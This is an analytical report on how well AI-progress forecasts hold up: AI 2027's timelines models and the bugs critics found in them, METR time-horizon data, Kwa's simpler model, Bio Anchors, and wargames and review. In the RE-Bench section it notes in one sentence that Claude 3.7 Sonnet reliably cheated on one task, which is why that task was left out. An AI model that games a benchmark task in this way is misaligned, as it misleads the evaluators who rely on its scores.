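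Much of AI 2027 is conditional, as in "if coding is automated, superintelligence follows within a year". When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and researchers are still preparing a better test. Long-range questions have barely begun to resolve. To study cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

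AI systems have also shared human forecasters' blind spot about AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander asked the institute's experts whether a system could be told to assume the AI Futures Project's views when forecasting. They said that a system given this instruction just raises all its numbers without working out what those views imply.

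### How outcomes leak into tests on past questions

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test an AI forecaster on questions that have already resolved. They might take a question from 2024 and ask the system to answer as if it were still 2024. But the outcome may be in the model's training data, particularly if the developer is wrong about where those data end. If the system searches the web, the search engine may also misdate an article written after the event and return it. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The Metaculus synthesis cites an experiment in which models told to ignore outcomes in their training data had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models trained without them.

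A small leak of answers is enough to change the result. On past questions from ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. If the system had seen the answers to 3% of the questions and got those exactly right, its score on the rest would be 0.108/0.97, or 0.1113, and its lead would be gone. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, and a system runs many searches for each question. They also tested it on 64 live questions, where no outcome could leak, but compared it with market prices instead of superforecasters. They said the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

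ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions. This only works for questions about the future. Asking a current model what it would have predicted in April 2025 would not give a fair comparison with AI 2027, because the model's training data may include what happened in the rest of 2025.

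## Testing forecasting models on past data

An equation can't learn outcomes from training data, but the people who choose it may already know them. If they know that AI progress sped up in 2024, they can pick a curve that bends upwards in 2024 and then point out that it matches history. How strongly such a match supports the forecast depends on what the modellers had seen when they made their choices.

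### Fit, backcast and withheld data

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its curve passes close to the known data points. The remaining error is measured on those same points, and a small error is easy to achieve with enough parameters. When AI 2027 came out, METR's series of time horizons had 11 points, while the simpler of the scenario's two timelines models has about nine parameters.

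A backcast is a harder test because the modeller sets the model's numbers using present data rather than past data. If horizons had doubled every 4.5 months to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, GPT-3, released 57 months earlier, would have had a horizon of about 0.14 seconds. It was about 2 seconds in METR's data, so a constant doubling time of 4.5 months doesn't describe the whole period. A match would have been weaker evidence if the modeller had chosen the doubling time knowing GPT-3's score.

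The most convincing test uses withheld data, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR assumes that an AI's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and reads the time horizon off that curve. To compare this curve with alternatives, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to an AI's results on the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because the remaining data would have included nearly identical tasks. A curve with the same steepness for every AI predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each AI adds more noise than information.

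However, METR was testing the curve it uses to measure horizons, not a claim about how they grow. To test a claim about growth, researchers have to leave out the latest models and predict their horizons from those of earlier models.

### The formula behind AI 2027's dates

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model extends the 80% horizon from 15 minutes until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that threshold at 10 years of human work and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. They gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They gave most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

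Their write-up described this curve in words. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, turned the description into a formula in June 2025, as part of a long critique of the model and its code. Let T0 be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The doublings then take T0, (1 − α)T0, (1 − α)²T0 and so on, and the time needed for n of them is the sum of a geometric series:

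t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T0, so the number of doublings by time t is n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α). The horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon. Substituting for n gives:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58. The curve starts out close to plain exponential growth and then leaves it far behind:

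| Time since start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 year | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 2 years | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 years | 9,900 hours (about five working years) | 64 hours |
| 45 months | infinite | 256 hours |

These figures leave out the speedup of AI research by AI itself, which the model adds on top and which brings every date forward.

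For more than a year, the two columns were so close that they were hard to distinguish using data. METR published its 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos about 14.5 months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For that date, shrinking doubling times give 3.2 hours and constant ones give 2.3 hours. The first is closer to METR's estimate, but METR says that its choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. It also finds that fitting equally reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models.

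The choice of threshold also matters much less when each doubling takes less time than the last. Starting from 15 minutes, 1.5 months of work (about 250 hours) is 10 doublings away, and 10 years (about 20,000 hours) is a little over 16. The second threshold arrives more than two years after the first if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months after if it shrinks.

### Infinity after 45 months

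The formula breaks down when αt/T0 reaches 1, which happens at t = T0/α, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time because each is shorter than the last. T0/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon H0, so, as titotal pointed out, an AI that starts with a horizon of one nanosecond reaches a trillion years before the 45 months are up. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

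Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length in late 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They think the time a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. On the shifted curve, an AI with a horizon of one millisecond is almost 20 doublings short of 15 minutes. Its first doubling takes about 36 months, and its horizon becomes infinite after 30 years.

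This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make 45 months any better supported. The date depends entirely on two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10%. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling time an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which moves the point of infinity between 25 and 90 months. They gave no range for the 10%, but at 8% the curve becomes infinite after 56 months, and at 12% after less than 38. Lifland added a range for this number in his May 2025 revision.

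The larger disagreement was over whether to use a superexponential curve at all. The original write-up supported it partly by arguing that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal objected that this would make progress look faster than it was, because release dates would bunch together without any speedup in the underlying advances. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. He and Kokotajlo also conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but by late 2025 they believed they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

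Forecasters who expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially rely mainly on an argument from METR's original paper. If an AI can do every task that human experts can do, at a given success rate, then no task is too long for it and its horizon at that rate is infinite. If such an AI ever exists, horizons must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks consist largely of planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that this faster growth has already begun for large software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI can keep noticing and fixing its errors.

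All of this concerns where the curve ends up and leaves open when it starts to bend and how sharply. Lifland checked the shape against his intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, and only then working out what his estimates implied. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier between tasks that take hours and tasks that take weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By his own judgement, the formula's constant 10% is therefore too aggressive at first and too cautious later. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple.

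### Running the model backwards

In the model, AI starts out making research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and in Lifland's median case the multiplier reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran this part of the simulation backwards to 2022 and got a speed of about 0.6, which makes no sense if 1 is the speed without AI. It also implies that research became 83% faster between 2022 and 2025 (1.1/0.6 = 1.83). titotal gave the increase as 66%, which would need a 2022 value of about 0.66, so one of the quoted figures must be rough. Either increase contradicts Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster.

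Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the problem to a bug. The code increased the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal ratios, so its halfway value was the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had intended to increase only the part above 1 this way, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a halfway value of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The corrected multiplier approaches 1 going back in time and never falls below it. This correction alone delayed the model's median date by nine months.

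Before looking at the new version's backcast, they collected six estimates, including their own, of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The corrected curve came reasonably close to these estimates. But nobody had measured the speedups, so the check showed only that the model now matches what its authors and a few others believe about the past.

Even accurate knowledge of past speeds would do little to narrow the forecast of later ones. Using the original equation, titotal calculated that a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 would lead to a speed of only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives. The corrected equation also gives speeds close to 1 and 1.1 for those years but leads to 8.5.

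titotal then ran the time horizons backwards, using Jurkovic's median values. The superexponential curve missed the historical data badly, and the exponential one was closer but still not good. Lifland found the same pattern with his own values. Once he had fixed the bug, the superexponential curve fitted the past well. The exponential curve now missed the three earliest models by more, though it did better on models from 2024 onwards. The faulty code had slowed past research to little more than half speed, which flattened the early part of both curves.

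The AI Futures Project says that the good fit is "in significant part due to luck", because nobody had run the backcast before publication. This makes the fit somewhat more persuasive, since nobody tuned the curve to produce it. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that backcasts deserve little weight, because METR's series is short and noisy and joins three sets of tasks with different properties. If so, the good fit is only weak evidence for the model, just as a bad one would have been only weak evidence against it. The backcast was still clearly worthwhile as a way of finding mistakes, since Lifland and Kokotajlo say they would have noticed and fixed the bug if they had run one before publication.

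The forecasters first replied that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that a significant change was plausible. Correcting all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid each critic $500 and described corrections of this size as normal in a young field. They may be normal, but the model's range of dates did not account for them, because each simulated run drew different parameter values but used the same faulty code.

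### A graph that did not come from the model

The horizon graph on AI 2027's website, which many more people saw than read the code, was not a run of either timelines model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. When he compared it with simulated runs that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, the curve lay at the edge of those runs. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the graph with METR's new results added and treated those results as mild support for the forecast.

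Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that they should have used a real run or labelled the curve clearly. They later found that the drawing code mistakenly made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. They apologised, reworded the website and published a new graph that includes actual runs of the model.

They also pointed out that the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model. New results that matched the curve were therefore ahead of the model, so a correct graph would have made their case look better. They are right about the direction of the error, which is also why the time horizon's grade for 2025 was better on the corrected curve. But people who watched new points land on the published graph mistakenly thought they were seeing a test of the model.

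### Six curves through the same points

titotal's most general objection was that METR's data are compatible with too many futures. For example, two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the points about equally well. One was the superexponential formula, with each doubling about 8.4% shorter than the last, and it reached infinity before 2030. The other, whose growth rate rises steadily, reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

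titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story for why some of the points should count less than others. They reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder at very different times:

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
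| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues at a constant rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The growth rate itself rises steadily | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed with it, saying that it would have suited their own blog. They think that arguments from outside the data have to decide between such curves, and they have given theirs. A reader who finds those arguments weak is left with dates from 2026 to never.

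The first two curves already look wrong. They required an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by mid-2026, but in May of that year the longest horizon METR had measured was about three hours. The long-run trend, starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, would have given only about one hour by then. The other three curves remain possible, and one of them never reaches a superhuman coder.

### What one later measurement can show

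METR's original report of March 2025 found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months in the most recent part of the data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its horizon can be used to test both rates on data that nobody had in March. The test uses horizons for 50% success and a starting value of 60 minutes, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

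| Rule available by April 2025 | Horizon predicted for 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | about 150 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 240 minutes |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | about 260 minutes |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | about 355 minutes |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

The two middle rows borrow AI 2027's growth rates, which its authors chose for the 80% horizon, so they are only approximate here.

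The measurement is consistent with all three faster rules but counts against the long-run trend, whose prediction falls just outside the interval. If the 60-minute starting point were exact, the interval would correspond to a doubling time between 76 and 182 days. But METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from 106, even a 7-month doubling time would give about 260 minutes, which is inside the interval for the later model. The true uncertainty about growth is smaller than this suggests, because both models attempted many of the same tasks, and a task that is easier than METR believes raises both horizons.

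A single endpoint, however precise, can't show that growth is speeding up, because two measurements give only the average rate between them. Testing whether the rate rose along the way, as AI 2027's preferred curve requires, would take at least a third measurement, and the difference between 240 and 260 minutes is far too small to detect with METR's tasks.

The verdict also depends on which model is tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few days before Claude Opus 4.5. On the older set of tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 173 minutes (81 to 411), compared with 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 7-month rule predicts about 135 minutes for that date and the 3.5-month rule about 320, so the result is closer to the slower trend. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the LessWrong copy of the reply, recalled that Kokotajlo had noted a likely return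 to the 7-month trend after seeing this result. Claude Opus 4.5 then favored the faster trend. Using the best model available is a sensible rule, but the tester also has to choose the date in advance.

### A yardstick that changes

METR revised its measurements after the test date. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320 minutes, but cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. As a result, the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come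 from a slightly different range of difficulty.

METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but its data included Claude Opus 4.5. Testing that figure against Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore measure how well the trend fits data used to calculate it, rather than how well it forecasts.

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had dropped by the full 20%, it would have gone from 320 minutes to 256, almost exactly the figure for the third rule in the table.

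The same review used Claude Opus 4.6 to test what else could affect the results. The model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when the review left out the tasks that METR has made public. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* had made a similar complaint about Claude Opus 4.5, arguing that success on a few long tasks, through luck or overfitting, can greatly raise a horizon.

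In another check, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

Human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It expects this noise to inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

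These problems are worst for the most capable models, because few of the tasks are still too hard for them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The data are therefore becoming less reliable just as the competing curves begin to diverge.

### Why growth sped up

If horizons did grow faster from 2024, a superexponential curve is one possible explanation. titotal's critique listed others, including a one-off jump to a faster exponential and a temporary burst. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* favours the burst. It attributes the faster growth to companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and predicts that growth will slow once this training takes up a large share of their computing power.

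Kokotajlo leaned the same way in December 2025, although his own model included a superexponential curve. He noticed that scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, including benchmarks that nobody expects to be superexponential. A shared cause, such as more reinforcement learning, explains this better than a property of time horizons does. He still thought the faster growth might be the start of the superexponential curve's rise to infinity.

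### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps METR's time-horizon trend but adds more components. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the first stage, the time horizon grows with effective compute until an AI can do all of a company's coding. Along the way, AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

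In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose directions and experiments well. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. Whether this leads to an explosion depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the median case it does not. In that case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter.

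The old model assumed that software progress never gets harder, so doubling the research effort would permanently double the pace of progress. The new model corrects this mistake, which no bug fix would have caught. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters had not realised they were assuming this. It also says that data support only some of the parameters and that the others are intuitive guesses.

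Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counted 33 parameters and built a version with 8, which he published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations. The first gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^c × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining 1 − f, so their effort per task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when half the tasks are automated and 100 when 99% are. The exponents a and c set the returns to labour and computing power, and a larger β means that software becomes harder to improve as it gets better. The second equation gives the automated share:

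f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

CS is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. With Kwa's ranges, going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's simpler model leaves out research taste, superexponential horizons and the possibility of complete automation. Its median date for 99% automation is still 2032, close to the larger model's date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's settings. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But he also found that changing one of its parameters, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter's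 value, and his model doesn't use them.

Fewer parameters make a model easier to understand, but they don't mean that anyone has tested it. The evidence from the past is much the same for both:

| Part of the model | AI Futures Project | Kwa | What past data can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and staff | estimated series that slow down later | computing power grows 2.6 times and staff 2 times a year until 2029 | recent growth, but not the slowdown |
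| Software efficiency | estimated with the help of time horizons | growing 5 times a year in January 2026 | past growth, very roughly |
| From effective compute to ability | time horizon, then a guessed threshold for full automation | share of research tasks automated | horizons so far, but neither the threshold nor the share |
| Effect of automation on research | a detailed model of coding and experiments | the factor 1/(1 − f) | almost nothing before 2025 |
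| Research taste | modelled separately | left out | how fast AI passed through the human range on other skills |

Kwa would like to backtest his model on data from before 2026 but says this is "likely not feasible". He is mainly modelling the effect of automation, which was minimal before 2025. The same is true of the larger model. Both forecasts therefore depend on the part of the model with the least historical data. Their agreement on 2032 is weak support because Kwa started from the larger model and took his ranges from educated guesses and other people's forecasting models.

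The METR report of November 2026 was the first real chance to test this part on new data. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from the report, which had almost no probability under the larger model. Kwa's equations would not have predicted it either. Even with the labour exponent at the top of his range, 0.35, a 1.7-fold speedup of software progress requires AI to do about 78% of research tasks, since (1/0.22)^0.35 is about 1.7. He had put the share at 25 to 50% in January, and only settings near the fast edge of his ranges reach 78% by November. If the contested 1.7-fold estimate is roughly right, both models predicted too little acceleration.

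### What became of the biological anchors

An older model, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, can now be checked against six years of events. Cotra forecast when AI would transform the world by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody could afford it. She based the first estimate on several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. To estimate the date, she projected spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers reach the same result with less computation. Her median date was around 2050.

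Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's Bio Anchors model. It relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the model's inputs, and those of a successor by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. She expected effective compute for the largest models to grow about 3.6 times a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3. It grew about 10.7 times a year, with computing power contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.

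Errors in a growth rate compound. After five years, effective compute that grows 10.7 times a year is about 230 times larger than if it had grown 3.6 times a year. In the model, effective compute had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude to get from GPT-3 to the middle of the anchors. That takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two rates. Crox found that, with the corrected inputs, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030 for AGI instead of the early 2040s.

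Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous system from 2012, halved about every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered the figure to about 30% because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which nobody could do for an AI that did not yet exist. AlexNet's task was hard in 2012 but soon became easy, and by then researchers had already found most of the savings. At the frontier, efficiency grew by about 200% a year. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from the adjustment and the rest from the choice of task.

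She had warned readers about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and saying she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this in an early critique and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. The anchors attracted most of the argument but mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

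The corrected date of 2030 is not a successful backtest. Data since 2020 can be used to check how fast effective compute grew, but not whether the anchors give the right amount for AGI, because nobody has built AGI. Even the 200% is uncertain. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more computing power, a comparison between models attributes some of the algorithms' contribution to hardware, and if they tend to use less, it attributes too much to algorithms. A reader of the retrospective raised the possibility that social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance, in which case a higher figure for algorithmic progress would just have led to adjustments elsewhere.

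Cotra let readers change her numbers and see the effect. But as the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out a couple of years later, she entered algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as single values rather than ranges. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Lifland and Jurkovic also used a single value in 2025, when they made each doubling take exactly 10% less time than the one before.

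## Judgement, expert review and wargames as evidence

AI 2027 relies on judgement for most of the numbers in its models, because past data settled few of them. Its authors also ran wargames, sent drafts to many reviewers and asked outside forecasters for separate estimates. How much any of this supports the scenario depends on which part it informed and whether a different result would have changed that part.

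### Writing the story twice

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls writing a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in the middle of that year, Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

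Writing this way is a good test of consistency. An author who has to describe what Beijing does in the month after a theft soon notices if two assumptions clash. But a consistent story can still be false. AI 2027, for example, has two endings that its authors found consistent with the same beginning.

The date came from Kokotajlo's judgement. As Lifland tells it, Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, in which it has to notice and correct its own mistakes. Companies had done little training aimed at such tasks, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would last beyond 2027 if its trend continued. Lifland, the first draft's other main author, was then expecting AGI in the mid-2030s, most of a decade later than Kokotajlo. His work on the timelines forecast later brought his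 median forward to about 2031.

### What the wargames can show

Sources differ on how many wargames have been run. The scenario's front page says about 25, while the AI Futures Project says "more than a dozen" in one place and "over 30" in another, perhaps because it counted at different times. It also says that hundreds of people have taken part. Each four-hour game seats 8 to 14 people, so 25 games would have room for 200 to 350 players, and a dozen would have room for fewer than 170.

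Past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They should have a good idea of how an AI company or a congressional office works. The project doesn't mention any Chinese officials among the players, so the moves made for Beijing were probably outsiders' guesses.

Most of the games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in all of them, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. Reading these frequencies as probabilities would be a mistake. Every game begins after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, so the frequencies apply at best to a world where that has happened. The games also share their organisers and basic design, so a mistake in the design would affect all of them, however many were run.

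A wargame is better at revealing possibilities. Somebody playing the White House may try a move that the forecasters never considered, and the person playing China then has to respond. If the move makes sense, a single game is enough reason to add it to the possibilities they consider. The game is much weaker evidence that a real president would do the same when the stakes are real. An outcome's absence from the games is also only weak evidence against it. Something that occurs in one game out of twenty has a 28% chance of never appearing in 25 games (0.95²⁵).

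### Who reviewed what

Kokotajlo and colleagues received feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. The AI Futures Project says that hundreds reviewed the text, and it thanks about 80 by name. One of them is Gary Marcus, who predicts that there will be no AGI by the end of 2027, so being thanked does not imply endorsement. On the front page, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommends the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but he prefaces this with "Nobody has a crystal ball" and does not vouch for its dates.

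These reviewers mostly read the scenario. The team sent the write-up of its timelines model to everyone who received the later drafts, but believes almost none of them looked at it. The team had put only about 5% as much effort into the model as into the scenario. It asked a few people, most notably the forecasters at FutureSearch, to review the timelines forecast, but mainly wanted them to estimate the parameters. None of them raised the problems that titotal later found in his spare time by reading the write-up and about 300 lines of code.

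The economist Tyler Cowen thought titotal's critique showed that the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the AI 2027 website, says the drafts went through the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project. That may well be true of the story, but almost none of that review covered the model.

A journal editor would also have picked reviewers independent of the authors, whereas AI 2027's authors mostly circulated private documents to people they had selected. Outsiders can't see which objections the authors heard and rejected. CFG reviewed its own AI scenarios more formally, convening an independent group of experts for structured feedback sessions. Such sessions make it harder for all the reviewers to skip the same appendix, though they don't make the scenarios more accurate.

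### The RE-Bench curve

Judgement enters the model most clearly in the date at which AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. The more complex of the two timelines models, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from that date and adds the time AI needs to progress from the benchmark to real work. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that an AI could too easily pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They counted the benchmark as mastered at a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

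To estimate when AI would get there, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling:

S(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

S is the score at time t, U is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Setting S to 1.5 and solving for t gives:

t = m + ln(1.5 / (U − 1.5)) / k

As the ceiling U falls towards 1.5, the logarithm grows without limit, and below 1.5 the curve never reaches saturation. The saturation date can therefore depend heavily on the choice of ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic set it at 2.0, give or take 0.25, although the estimates in METR's paper on the benchmark average 1.67. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the saturation date by only about half a year.

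titotal objected that nobody can read the ceiling off the data until the curve has clearly passed its midpoint. When he let a computer choose the ceiling along with everything else, the fitted curve had nearly levelled off already, at a score of about 0.5. He also pointed out that every ceiling the forecasters tried was well above 1.5, so the date was bound to look stable. With a ceiling of 1.4 it would have been never. In December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to their claim.

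Later results help to settle part of this. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, so the curve that levelled off at 0.5 was wrong, and Lifland was right to reject it. He had argued at the time that it made no sense to give weight to such a fit when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. But the later score doesn't reveal the true ceiling either. If the scores are comparable, logistic curves that pass through 0.6 in late February 2025 and 1.13 at the end of the year reach 1.5 at these times:

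| Ceiling | Score reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | July 2026 |
| 2.0 | August 2026 |
| 1.75 | October 2026 |
| 1.67 | around the end of 2026 |
| 1.55 | mid-2027 |
| 1.4 | never |

The ceilings that the forecasters tried differ by only about three months. Most of the uncertainty comes from lower ceilings, which they didn't try.

titotal's other discovery was that the simulation didn't use the curve at all. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The code used dates that each forecaster had set by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, because he thought it had left these dates out. He then found them in a table he had overlooked, apologised for the word "falsehood" and corrected his post. He still thought the write-up gave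 the impression that the fitted curve fed into the simulation, and Lifland agreed that it needed to be clearer.

Lifland strongly favours adjusting a quantitative estimate by intuition, since a forecaster usually knows things that the curve leaves out. That is reasonable, and the curve's ceiling of 0.5 shows what can go wrong without judgement. But an adjustment should follow from its stated reason. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the curve was probably slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, which is a reason for later dates. Lifland's interval does extend much later than the curve's, but Jurkovic's begins and ends earlier.

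Lifland and Kokotajlo also conceded that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model. It was partly left over from a version they built before METR published its work on time horizons.

### Where separate forecasters disagreed

After RE-Bench, the model adds seven gaps that AI must cross to become a superhuman coder. Each forecaster estimated how many months each gap would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for two of them, longer time horizons and lower cost with higher speed, and estimated the other five much less rigorously. Adding up the medians for each group gives:

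| Gaps | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two with better data | 25 months | 22 months | 26 months |
| The other five | 18 months | 11 months | 48 months |

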